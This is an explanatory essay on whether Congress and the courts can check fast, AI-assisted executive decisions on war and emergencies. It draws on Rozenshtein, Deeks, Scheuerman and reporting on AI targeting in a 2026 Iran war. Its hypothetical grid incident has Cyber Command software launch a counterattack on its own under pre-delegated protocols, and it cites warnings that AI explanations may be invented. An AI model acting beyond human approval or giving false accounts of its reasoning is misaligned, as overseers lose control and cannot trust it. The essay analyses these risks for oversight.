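# Can Congress and the Courts Check Decisions Made at the Speed of AI?

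## What does it mean for a decision to outrun Congress and the courts?

The US Constitution splits decisions about war, emergencies and public money among three branches. Congress makes the law and supplies the money, the president carries out the law and commands the armed forces, and the courts decide, when someone brings a case, whether an act was lawful. Artificial intelligence (AI) has raised the worry that Congress and the courts will respond only after the outcome is fixed, and that they will never catch up. Military and security agencies can use software to sense, choose or act at machine speed, which ranges from milliseconds to minutes and is too fast for a person to consider each step.

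A decision outruns Congress and the courts when the act is finished, or too far along to stop, before they can respond, and nothing they do later can restore what was there before. Such an act is usually called a fait accompli. Irreversibility matters as much as speed because governments do many things faster than any court can sit, and many of those actions can easily be undone later.

### Who decides on war, and who judges

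The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025) explains how the Constitution divides war powers between Congress and the president. Article I gives Congress the power to declare war, to establish, fund and regulate the armed forces, to make rules about captures on land and water, and to grant letters of marque and reprisal, which licensed private ships to raid an enemy's. Congress can fund an army for no more than two years at a time, so it must regularly decide whether to renew the money. Article II makes the president commander in chief. After the Civil War, Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote that Congress may pass any law essential to fighting a war, except one that interferes with the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns.

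Sudden attack has always been a difficult case for checks on the president. When the Supreme Court upheld President Lincoln's blockade of southern ports, it reasoned that a president may not start a war but must resist an invasion "without waiting for any special legislative authority". American law has therefore let presidents act quickly in defence since the 1860s at the latest, and presidents have claimed much broader authority since then.

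Courts have mostly declined to rule on whether a president may use force. If they did rule, they would probably start from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the 1952 case that ended President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. In Jackson's view, presidential power is strongest where Congress has authorised the act, weakest where Congress has forbidden it, and uncertain where Congress has kept silent. Congress's silence can later count in a president's favour. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), a case about a hostage agreement with Iran, the Supreme Court found that Congress had accepted the practice of presidents settling claims with foreign governments by executive agreement, partly because Congress had not objected for years and had rejected bills to limit it. If Congress tries to limit a president's actions and fails, it may therefore leave the next president with a stronger legal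 claim than the last one had.

The difference in pace between the branches is deliberate. In *The Federalist 70*, a March 1788 newspaper essay defending the proposed Constitution, Alexander Hamilton argued against a plural executive or a president bound by a council. He wanted "energy" in the executive and thought a single person would supply it, because "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" (dispatch means speed) come more readily from one person than from many and weaken as the number grows. But he thought quick decision in a legislature was "oftener an evil than a benefit", because party quarrels, though they sometimes block good plans, make people deliberate and restrain a majority's excesses.

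Much of the essay concerns blame rather than speed. Hamilton thought a single executive was easier to watch, because the members of a council can each claim that the others overruled them, and the public never learns whom to punish. This argument seems to bear on AI more directly than the famous phrase about dispatch. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds acts with dispatch, but can say afterwards that the software chose. Hamilton's case for a fast executive depended on the executive having no such excuse.

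### Checks before the act and checks after it

A prior check is a control that an official must satisfy before acting, such as a warrant or an authorising statute. An after-the-fact check, such as a hearing, a lawsuit or a vote to bring forces home, works only once the act has begun or ended. If Congress does nothing, a president who needs prior permission may not act, but an action the president has already taken stands.

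Even in a world without computers, the president's veto would make it even harder for Congress to stop a war once it has begun. A bare majority in either chamber can refuse to authorise a war by statute, but ending one over a veto takes two thirds of both chambers (290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes). The same president could therefore lose a vote before a war and survive one afterwards without any member changing their mind. Congress can refuse new money without a supermajority, but by then the forces are in the field and it has usually paid for them.

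Pre-delegation makes it harder to say whether a decision has outrun Congress. It means authorizing a subordinate or a machine in advance to act under stated conditions without asking again, and it is common in financial law. Menon (2026) describes how, in a crisis, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, turn to statutes meant to prevent a collapse before Congress can act. The conditions that trigger these statutes are deliberately vague, such as "unusual and exigent" circumstances. Congress did give permission, but long before the event and for situations it could only guess at. Legislators who know they will be slow can decide early, but they have to be less precise.

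A late check is more useful when the act can still be stopped or reversed. A court can order the government to refund a tax, and Congress can stop a programme by cutting off its funding. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that a president had exceeded his authority by ordering the capture of American ships sailing from French ports, since Congress had authorised captures only of ships sailing to them. The ruling came years after the capture, but an owner can still get back a ship or its price. No ruling or law can bring back people killed in a strike, or restore the secrecy of information that a foreign government has already read. War is harder to classify, because ending it also depends on the other side.

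The speed of a decision is also a poor guide to whether it can be reversed. In the mid-1990s, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions state the executive branch's own reading of the law, considered a deployment of 20,000 ground troops to Bosnia. Its lawyers conceded that ground troops can be far harder to withdraw than forces sent for air strikes, even though an army takes longer to arrive. Aircraft can leave the next day, but the damage from their bombs remains.

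Judges can respond to this problem by stepping in earlier. *Who Controls Constitutional Time?*, an essay on the Supreme Court's emergency orders, gives the example of the Clean Power Plan, an Obama-era rule on emissions from power stations. The justices suspended the rule before the lower courts had finished reviewing it because, according to the essay, they wanted their eventual judgment to have some practical force. But a court that hurries gives up some of the deliberation and reasoned explanation on which its authority rests.

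### Force, emergencies and AI development

"Strategic choice" can mean using force abroad, invoking emergency powers at home, or directing how AI itself develops. These happen on quite different timescales.

The worry about speed is most natural for military force, since a strike can be over in an hour and deaths cannot be reversed. But choosing a target and going to war are separate decisions. Software may pick the thousandth target in seconds, in a war that officials spent weeks planning. Congress does not vote on individual targets, and nobody expects it to. It has a constitutional claim to a say in the war itself, and fast targeting does not by itself show that officials decided on war too quickly for Congress to vote.

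A president can declare a national emergency at home with a signature, which gives access to 123 statutory powers, according to a 2019 count cited by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. President Trump used one of them, a military construction law, after Congress had refused him the full sum he wanted for a border wall. Because a wall takes a long time to build, Congress had time to vote. Majorities in both chambers voted to end the emergency over his veto, but they fell short of the required two thirds of those voting. The House voted 248 to 181, with 286 votes needed, and the Senate voted 53 to 36, with 60 needed.

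The American states had similar trouble during the pandemic. Weiss (2021), in *Binding the Bound*, surveyed the emergency statutes of all fifty and found that they leave every substantive decision to the governor. The legislature can only end the emergency or accept all of the governor's decisions. This is a drafting fault, and Weiss proposes to fix it with a fast-track approval vote, which would make legislators deliberate while the governor still sets policy. The financial statutes are a better example of real urgency, because a bank run may move too fast for even a quick vote.

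The argument about speed applies least well to government direction of AI development. A government steers AI by buying models, giving a company access to classified data, or deciding which systems its agencies may use. Budgets and contracts take months, and Congress must appropriate any public money spent, so a prior check exists, at least on paper. The results may be hard to reverse, however. Cutting off funds can stop the next round of training, but it cannot erase what engineers learned from the last one or retrieve a model that somebody has copied. If Congress gets involved late in such decisions, secrecy and lack of interest are likelier causes than machine speed, though rapid progress in AI could still make a law out of date soon after it passes.

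### The clocks in the law

For some acts, the law sets how long officials must wait beforehand and how soon they must answer for them afterwards, but no statute sets how long a strike or a cyber response takes.

| Act | Wait before acting | Answer afterwards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending forces into hostilities without authorisation from Congress | No set period | Report within 48 hours; withdrawal within 60 days of the report, or of the day it fell due if earlier; up to 30 more days for a safe withdrawal | Congressional Research Service |
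| Leaving the Treaty on Open Skies | At least 120 days' notice to Congress | No set period | Congressional Research Service |
| Concluding an international agreement other than a treaty | No general period | Monthly report on the previous month's agreements | Congressional Research Service |
| Spending on an army | A vote of Congress, good for two years at most | The next vote | Constitution, Article I |

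The periods for hostilities come from the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 statute on the unauthorised use of force. A ten-minute cyber exchange would end 47 hours and 50 minutes before the first report was due, but a night of bombing by the aircraft of 1973 would also have ended well before then. Any operation shorter than two days ends before the report is due, and any operation shorter than two months ends before the deadline for withdrawal. Cutting an operation from a night to ten minutes therefore doesn't affect whether it ends before either deadline, though it could matter a great deal to the officers and lawyers in the executive branch who used to have that night to think.

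The Open Skies row describes a prior check that the executive branch rejected for reasons unrelated to speed. The treaty lets its members fly unarmed observation flights over one another's territory, and Congress had required 120 days' notice before the United States left it. In 2020 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that this requirement was unconstitutional because it interfered with the president's exclusive power over treaties and diplomacy. Such opinions do not bind the courts or Congress, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the executive branch generally treats them as binding on itself, so a notice requirement offers little protection once the Office concludes that the president can ignore it.

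### Scheuerman on acceleration

The idea that speed favours presidents is older than the worry about AI. Its main theorist is the political scientist William Scheuerman. His *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002) starts from "social acceleration", the idea that technology, social institutions and everyday life are all moving faster, each tending to speed up the others. Because the executive is the branch best equipped for rapid action, it should gain most if society increasingly demands rapid responses. A legislature can hurry too, but it risks giving up the slow deliberation that justifies its privileged place, and on this point Scheuerman quotes Hamilton's line about promptitude. His *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time*, first published in 2004, extends the diagnosis to the courts, whose deliberateness served well in the age of the horse and buggy but may now be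 a liability. *Time and the Separation of Powers* (Scheuerman, 2024) still treats acceleration as a threat to the balance among the branches.

The historical evidence comes largely from economic policy. *The Economic State of Emergency* (Scheuerman 2000) reports that nineteenth-century governments used emergency powers against invasion and rebellion, and before long against strikers, but almost never against an economic crisis as such. Then in 1933 President Roosevelt asked for power as great as he would have had in a foreign invasion. In 1970 President Nixon declared a national emergency over a postal strike. By the end of the century, such powers had become a more or less permanent tool of economic management in many democracies, which Scheuerman attributes to the quickening pace of capitalism.

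The pattern is real enough, but it is doubtful how much of it speed explains. Roosevelt had strong support in Congress, which gave him his powers by statute. Congress handed over authority, perhaps because it felt it was too slow, rather than being overtaken by events. Scheuerman himself wrote that only systematic empirical research could show whether acceleration enlarges executive power. In the much later *SLOMODEMO proposal*, van Kersbergen still finds that the wider theory of acceleration lacks causal and empirical precision.

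Scheuerman also doubts both halves of his contrast between a fast executive and a slow legislature. The modern executive is a collection of competing agencies that looks little like Hamilton's "one man," and even dictatorships can be slow. Legislators no longer spend weeks traveling or waiting for letters, and large numbers of people can now exchange views almost instantly, though he leaves open whether they can reason well at that pace.

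Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, argues that fast processes are not, as a general rule, harder for a state to control than slow ones. Governments may manage to regulate quick investment decisions within their borders, yet they have struggled with population ageing and global warming, which are very slow. Politicians also shape how urgent a matter appears. A leader may announce immediate action in public while consulting at length in private, or appear calm while pushing a quick solution behind the scenes. *Manufactured Emergencies*, in the *Yale Law Journal*, notes that US presidents have sometimes ignored any obligation to consult key legislators by asserting a need for secrecy and speed. The need is sometimes genuine, but the person asserting it usually gains if others believe it, so a claim that there was no time to ask Congress needs its own evidence.

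Scheuerman's theory concerns a drift of power over decades, and the fast executive it describes is still a person or a group of people. He did not have to consider software that acts in milliseconds, which is too fast even for a president. A president can control what such software does only through pre-delegation, by setting the conditions for its actions in advance.

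## Why would machine speed keep the checks permanently behind?

Legal scholars have begun to write about software that acts too fast even for a president. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, put the argument boldly in a lecture at the University of Toledo. He did not number his steps. Taken together with the work of Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia on whom he draws, they come to roughly this:

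1. AI shortens the time between detecting a threat and acting on it until no legislature or court, and often no person, can step in.
2. Rivals have the same tools, so a government that waits for permission expects to lose.
3. Once the act is complete, nobody can undo its results.
4. Official secrecy and the opacity of the software delay the moment when outsiders learn what happened and why.
5. Each completed act becomes a precedent for the next.

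Speed, rivalry and irreversibility would make Congress and the courts late on a particular occasion, and secrecy would delay them further. The argument that they would stay behind permanently depends on the claim about precedent, which Rozenshtein states in a sentence and does not develop.

### The power grid at 3:47 a.m.

Rozenshtein illustrates the argument with a hypothetical incident. At 3:47 a.m., a foreign military AI probes the industrial control systems of the eastern seaboard's electrical grid. Thirty milliseconds later, software at US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, detects the intrusion and calculates a 99.7 per cent probability that it is reconnaissance for a future attack. Within the next second, the software rejects monitoring and a counter-probe as inadequate and blocking as temporary. It selects a counterattack on the foreign military's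 command and control, determines that pre-delegated protocols allow it, and releases malware.

Three minutes after the probe, the adversary's air defences are offline, its communications are compromised and its own power grids are unstable. A Cyber Command officer learns of the finished operation at 3:51. The president hears about it over breakfast at 7:30. Congressional leaders find out later that day, when CNN reports it.

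Rozenshtein expects AI to enlarge presidential power in five ways. The scenario is an example of one of them, national security operations too fast and opaque to oversee. The other four are wider emergency powers, automated enforcement of every law, government messaging that floods public debate, and control of the bureaucracy through software trained on the president's preferences.

Machine speed explains only the first four minutes of this scenario. From 3:51 an officer knew what had happened and could have called the White House, yet the president slept or dressed for another three hours and 39 minutes. Congressional leaders learned from television because nobody had called them. A call at 3:52 would still have come too late to stop the counterattack, so the scenario does show a prior check failing because there was too little time. But the rest of the day's delay happened because people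 chose not to call.

It is also unclear why the counterattack had to be as fast as the detection. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports a lecture in which Deeks said that the United States and its allies will need to respond to incoming cyberattacks faster than people can. That is a good reason to let software block an intrusion. The federal government already does this. Rozenshtein says that its automated systems block more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year, or about 32 every second. An engineer can restore a connection that the software blocked by mistake.

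Attacking another country's air defences is a different kind of act from blocking an attack. In the scenario, the software rejects blocking because it would be temporary, but even a temporary block would give officials time to wake the president. An instant counterattack makes more sense if the adversary's next attempt would get through before anyone could meet, and Rozenshtein assumes something like this without arguing for it. People also wrote the protocols, presumably over weeks or months. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) also asks whether the Constitution lets a president defer to a machine on decisions that belong to the commander in chief.

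The claim that nobody can undo the results is stronger, mainly because of how the other government may react rather than because of the malware. Technicians can probably bring an air defence network back online, but they cannot take back the other government's reaction to losing it. In *The Double Black Box*, a podcast interview (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), Deeks compares the danger to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. Two countries' cyber tools could react to each other in the same way until people began to die. Deeks chose autonomous cyber operations as a case study partly because they show "how Congress can quickly fall out of the picture" on the use of force, where the Constitution gives it a large role. Such an exchange could also bypass the president.

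The claim about precedent is hard to reconcile with the claim about secrecy. Congress's silence helped the president in *Dames & Moore*, but Congress knew about the practice. If an operation stays classified and only a few people hear of it, Congress's silence is poor evidence that it agreed. A secret operation can still serve as a precedent inside the executive branch, where lawyers and commanders will remember that the last one went ahead without trouble. But it would weaken Congress's position in court only if Congress found out and then did nothing, and by then secrecy would no longer be what keeps Congress from acting.

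### How the double black box adds to the delay

In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks describes two kinds of opacity, one inside the other. The outer box is the secrecy that has long surrounded national security work. The inner box is the AI itself, because users and even programmers generally cannot tell how a system arrived at its recommendation. Her 2025 book of the same name is about what happens when agencies use AI behind that secrecy.

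The delay builds up in stages. First, somebody outside the operation has to learn that it took place. This is hard even for people with security clearances, since a Justice Department lawyer cleared to read about nuclear secrets on one case will know nothing of a counter-terrorism operation elsewhere. Next, that person has to discover that software played an important part in it. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, says Congress might not know how far a weapon acted autonomously, whether the software contributed to civilian deaths, or whether analysts used AI to produce a key intelligence report. Legislators may therefore not know which incidents deserve an investigation.

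Investigators also have to find out why the system did what it did. In a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, the information behind a judgment that a vehicle in drone footage is a target is spread across the whole network, not held in a single component. Some systems can produce explanations on request, but Deeks warns that these may be invented and still sound sensible. When a cabinet secretary gives Congress a poor answer, members can ask again and compare the answers, but this works less well on software. Even if investigators find out what went wrong, they still have to decide whether to blame the commander, the official who approved the system or the company that built it.

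Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box* reports that Martin Lederman of Georgetown University doubted that AI, if generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret techniques intelligence agencies already use. Rozenshtein made a similar point in conversation with Deeks, noting that people often give false reasons for what they did and sometimes believe them. Researchers are also trying to make AI systems easier to interpret. Deeks accepts that better explanations would help, but thinks most of her concerns would remain. She wrote the book assuming that AI able to match people at nearly all mental tasks was not imminent, and told Rozenshtein that the problem would be magnified if she was wrong.

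The outer box of secrecy seems to matter more for the question of delay, because Congress does not need to understand a system to stop it. Deeks imagines an official telling a committee that a targeting system had found a missile site in the mountains but had also, a couple of times, led the military to bomb a village. The official would not know why. Congress could still cut off the money until the system reached a set level of accuracy, but only if someone had told it about the village.

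### When Congress wants the president to go faster

So far the argument has assumed that Congress would object if it knew in time. In *Frictionless Government and Foreign Relations* (2024), Deeks and the law professor Kristen Eichensehr describe cases where it wouldn't. They use the term "frictionless government" for a situation in which both houses of Congress, both parties and the president's administration all strongly support the same policy, even if some members dissent. A rough sign is a vote with very few noes, or at least a veto-proof majority.

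In these conditions committees hold fewer hearings and ask for fewer briefings. When they do question officials, they may do it only as a formality, or to urge the administration on. Officials who expect no criticism have less reason to test their plans, and a civil servant with doubts has no ally in Congress to turn to. Courts are unlikely to matter much at the start, because national security lawsuits move slowly. If there is also a crisis, the pressure to act quickly cuts out the hearings and public debate that might have slowed the decision.

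Deeks and Eichensehr see elements of this in American policy on China, especially on technology. In 2018 Congress widened the government's power to review foreign investment, largely out of concern about China. The change was part of a defence bill that passed by 87 to 10 in the Senate and 359 to 54 in the House, though they caution that a vote on so large a bill is weak evidence of support for any one part. The House unanimously passed a bill to stop data brokers from giving Americans' sensitive data to China and other adversaries. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said he sometimes saw among Republicans almost "a rush to see who could out-China-hawk each other". Just Security's *Frictionless Government and the National Security Constitution*, a shorter piece on the same theme, describes the result as "a congressional shove" towards doing more and doing it faster.

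Rozenshtein thinks the same consensus drives much of AI policy, and he can imagine officials using it to argue that the country cannot risk delays in Congress. He asked Deeks whether Congress, during a race with China, would ever restrain military AI that occasionally bombed the wrong village, and she conceded that it might not. She put more hope in allies, who might insist on caution as a condition of working with the United States.

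All this makes it more likely that checks will come late, but it has little to do with machine speed. Congress passed its China laws over years, with ordinary votes. If it had a month to consider the counterattack on the foreign air defences, and badly wanted the president to be tough, it might well approve. The president's power would then be at its strongest in Justice Jackson's terms, and a judge would have little reason to interfere. More time helps only if some members of Congress want to use it to object.

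Deeks and Eichensehr use history to argue that Congress can fail as a check even when it agrees with the president. The internment of Japanese Americans, the conduct of the Vietnam War and the use of torture after the attacks of September 11 all rested on, or drew support from, statutes that passed by wide margins in both parties. In each case opposition grew later, after serious harm. These cases are good evidence that agreement can go badly wrong, but weaker evidence of how often it does, because they were chosen to illustrate the danger and Deeks and Eichensehr's own example of Ukraine went better. Congress gave Ukraine overwhelming support after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, but the administration held back some weapons for fear of escalation, and within months the parties were arguing over aid.

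Agreement about China has not stopped the courts from checking the president. In August 2020 President Trump issued orders against the Chinese-owned apps TikTok and WeChat, and three federal district courts blocked them before the end of that year. The Wilson Center (2024) judged that rivalry with China had not yet transformed relations among the three branches, although it had brought Congress and the executive closer together. Eichensehr herself expects the consensus to end at some point, but she says in Harvard Law Today's *What's the rub with frictionless government in U.S. foreign policy* that the country is nowhere near that point.

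### What would make the lag permanent?

A review that arrives late can still govern later decisions. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a military system makes one decision an hour and that a court or Congress needs 60 days to review the first one. By the time the review ends, the system has made 24 × 60 = 1,440 decisions. If the review produces a rule, that rule binds the system from decision 1,441 onward, provided that officials obey it and somebody applies it to the software.

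Making the system faster does not change this. At one decision a second, 5,184,000 decisions come before the verdict, and the rule binds the one after that. What matters is how long the agency goes on making the same kind of decision. Call that period T and the length of the review L, both in days. If T is longer than L, the share of decisions that the rule can govern is 1 − L/T. If T is no longer than L, the share is zero. The number of decisions an hour cancels out. With a 60-day review and one decision an hour, the results look like this:

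| How long the same kind of decision continues | Total decisions | Made before the verdict | Share the rule can govern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 720 | 720 | None |
| 60 days | 1,440 | 1,440 | None |
| 90 days | 2,160 | 1,440 | One third |
| 600 days | 14,400 | 1,440 | 90 per cent |

Machine speed alone therefore cannot keep the checks permanently behind. They would stay behind only if each case were also new, the cases stayed hidden, or officials ignored the rule.

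The checks could plausibly stay behind where AI changes quickly. If an agency replaced its system every 30 days, and each ruling covered only the version under review, every ruling would concern software the agency had already retired. How long a rule stayed useful would depend largely on how broadly it was written. A ruling on one model's error rate would soon be out of date, but a rule that no software may attack a foreign military network without the president's approval would apply to every later model.

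The double black box does the most damage in hidden cases, because a review cannot start until somebody knows there is something to review. If an agency kept the system secret for 300 days, the full delay would be 360 days, and 8,640 decisions would come before the verdict. If nobody ever found out, there would be no verdict. Frictionless government can have the same effect without secrecy, since a Congress that likes the policy may never begin a review.

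Officials can also ignore a rule that everyone knows about. Rozenshtein expects presidents to read limits on their AI use narrowly or disregard them, and worries that required human approval could become a rubber stamp. These problems don't depend on speed, as the dispute over notice for the Open Skies treaty showed.

Even officials who mean to obey a rule may find it hard to turn it into code. Deeks describes an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues in which 52 programmers, in three groups, wrote software to enforce a speed limit. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. Given the same driving data, their programs issued very different numbers of tickets. The programmers had to settle questions the law left open, such as whether three seconds of speeding deserved a ticket, or whether two offences within a few miles counted as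 one. A speed limit is about as clear as a law can be. A rule on proportionate force would leave far more to the programmer, so decision 1,441 might break it without anyone intending that.

The calculation also treats every decision as equally important, which is its main weakness. If the first decision starts a war, a rule that governs decision 1,441 comes too late to prevent it. A single irreversible act can justify most of Rozenshtein's alarm, whether or not Congress catches up afterwards. Decisions may also be hard to count. Patel points out that laws requiring notice to Congress presume separate, identifiable actions, whereas a system that supports commanders in battle may run day and night. Congress would first have to say which of the system's outputs counted as decisions.

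Past experience suggests that checks do come, though often late. Rozenshtein himself cites the reforms that followed the Church Committee, the Senate inquiry into intelligence abuses in the 1970s, and the Supreme Court's rulings against the government on detention after September 11. He also says that the presidency he warns of is not inevitable. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Jack Goldsmith pressed him on a related claim, that AI will increase a president's control over the bureaucracy. Rozenshtein accepted that the change might be one of degree and take a long time, but he still thought a president with 10 per cent more power would matter a great deal.

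His best evidence that the checks would stay behind permanently comes from emergency powers. He argues that a crisis may pass in 48 hours while the surveillance set up to deal with it stays in place for the next one. By his count, more than 40 national emergencies were still in force when he spoke, and Congress has had years to end many of them.

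## Which government decisions are really made at machine speed?

The emergencies that Congress left in force for years did not involve fast decisions, and neither do many decisions about war. Someone has to choose to start a campaign, commanders then choose what to strike, and some of their weapons, under standing orders, react automatically to an attack. Software can speed up all of this, but by very different amounts.

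### Starting a campaign

The American attack on Iran, which the Pentagon named Operation Epic Fury, began at 1:15 a.m. on February 28, 2026. The president ordered it, according to *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) from US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East. Negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that officials told Bloomberg the collapse left planners only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets.

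A few days is very little time for Congress to debate a war, but it is nowhere near machine speed. A public debate would also have warned Iran that an attack was coming. That is an argument for secrecy, which would apply even to a slow attack, and it mostly stopped applying once the bombing had begun. Congress then had months to vote on the war.

Software may still influence a decision to go to war. In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (2018), Deeks, Lubell and Murray pointed out that machine learning can predict likely outcomes and calculate the risks of competing options, which is roughly what a president wants from advisers before a war. But a president could take days to consider such a forecast. The danger would be a bad forecast, and members of Congress would need to know who had tested it. In the Iran war, officials have described AI as helping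 with targets, which is separate from deciding whether to attack.

### Choosing what to strike

For targeting, the military relied on the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the system. Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield. It identifies the unit best placed to hit a given target and generates plans for the strike, including the direction of attack and the munitions to use.

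The counts of targets struck are official figures from U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM). Its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said U.S. forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, as a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI notes. The later totals come from four CENTCOM fact sheets: one reported in WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, one on the first 13 days, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026), and the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) of April 6. Subtracting each total from the next gives a rough daily pace.

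| Period | Total struck by the end | Average per day in the period |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Second 24 hours | More than 1,250 | About 250 |
| Days 3 to 13 | About 6,000 | About 430 |
| Days 14 to 29 | More than 11,000 | About 310 |
| Days 30 to 38 | More than 13,000 | About 220 |

The pace fell by about three quarters on the second day and never returned to its first-day level. Software can run at the same speed every day, so something else must have set the limit, probably the supply of aircraft, munitions and targets that planners had prepared in advance. According to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026), General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic", meaning that forces engaged them in real time. The other 9,000 or so, about 69 per cent,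 presumably came from lists drawn up beforehand.

Officials have also made large claims about speed. Stanley (2026), in written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, credited Maven and a related data platform with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Cooper spoke more narrowly of "processes" that used to take hours or days, according to the trade news site DefenseScoop, and a process can be one step of many. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time for getting intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That may save an aircrew's life, but no general has claimed that anyone chose, reviewed and approved a building as a target that quickly.

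Cooper said that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for Central Command, told Bloomberg that the tools do not make targeting decisions and that target selection follows a rigorous legal process (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) likewise calls it a misunderstanding that people have left the process or approve strikes in seconds. Hawkins would not name the tools, but unnamed people told Manson that the military was using Maven together with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Stanley's testimony has since made Maven's role official, while the reports about Claude came from unnamed sources.

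Those statements leave open how much attention each target received. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that 20 people in an Army corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. If a team had to review 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break, 2,000 people could spend a combined 48 hours on each target, while 20 people could spend about 29 minutes. Central Command may have used far more than 20 people, and much of the labour that Maven replaces is probably sifting and copying. Still, a commander can truthfully say that people reviewed every target even if each one received a hundredth of the staff time it once did.

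By November the pace of the strikes looked less impressive. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published in *Newsweek* on November 26, O'Connor (2026) described Iran as still attacking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz as effectively blockaded. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory". According to unnamed sources cited by Axios, Cooper had told the White House in July that his list of targets was mostly exhausted. O'Connor slightly overstates the pace of the strikes, giving a total of 13,000 after a month, when CENTCOM had counted somewhat over 11,000.

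Feldstein's complaint is about strategy, but it also weakens the idea that fast targeting shuts Congress out. The 13,000 strikes in 38 days did not end the war. If they had, Congress would have been judging it after the fact, but Congress can still vote on a war that continues for nine months.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 156 to nearly 200, most of them children. According to Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm there as of June, although it had said the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base.

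Almost everything else about the cause rests on unnamed sources. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March, citing a US official, that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a preliminary finding, which CNN reported from its own sources, that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence. The school stood inside the base until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

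The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) traced how the old label stayed in the official targeting database. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the database, a 1980s system that often depends on people typing in updates. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but no one corrected the database.

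So a decade-old label led to the strike, and people had years to correct it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) goes further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because an internet search could have found the school. Albergotti's sources said that the base would have been a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance from a list the military had built over decades, and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets.

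Haste did matter in the last days before the attack. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a CNN report based on three unnamed people. They said that the Pentagon's targeting software had alerted users that some records needed rechecking, and that commanders set the alerts aside because they wanted to move quickly. Analysts had updated the records for mobile and more dangerous targets first. If this is right, the software gave a useful warning and people overrode it to meet a deadline that other people had set.

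According to Bloomberg's reconstruction, the wrong label passed through several rounds of human review, and some military personnel had expected Maven to catch inconsistencies in the intelligence. Reviewers who think a machine has already checked the records will probably check them less carefully. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had also shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site.

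Maven could not make checking old records as fast as planning strikes. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the Pentagon needed more than a year to update its most important targets there, the Los Angeles Times reported. Software that lets commanders attack 1,000 sites in a day is therefore more dangerous if the facts about those sites still arrive at the old pace. Speed does create this danger, but officials could have foreseen it long before the war.

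### Weapons that react by themselves

Automatic defence is the clearest case of decisions made at machine speed. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has carried on its ships since about 1980, has its own radar. Its software tracks an approaching object, calculates from its speed and path whether it threatens the ship, and then aims and fires. If the crew has switched on the automatic mode, nobody has to approve the shot. There may not be time for approval, because an anti-ship missile that flies at 300 metres a second and comes over the horizon 24 kilometres away will arrive in 80 seconds.

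This takes very little power from Congress. The Supreme Court accepted in the blockade case that a president may meet an attack without waiting for a statute, and an interceptor normally destroys only what is coming in. Mistakes can still be deadly. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. People also make such mistakes when they are rushed. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, and investigators, as O'Connor recalls, blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. A vote in Congress that morning would not have prevented such deaths, though better tests and rules of engagement might have.

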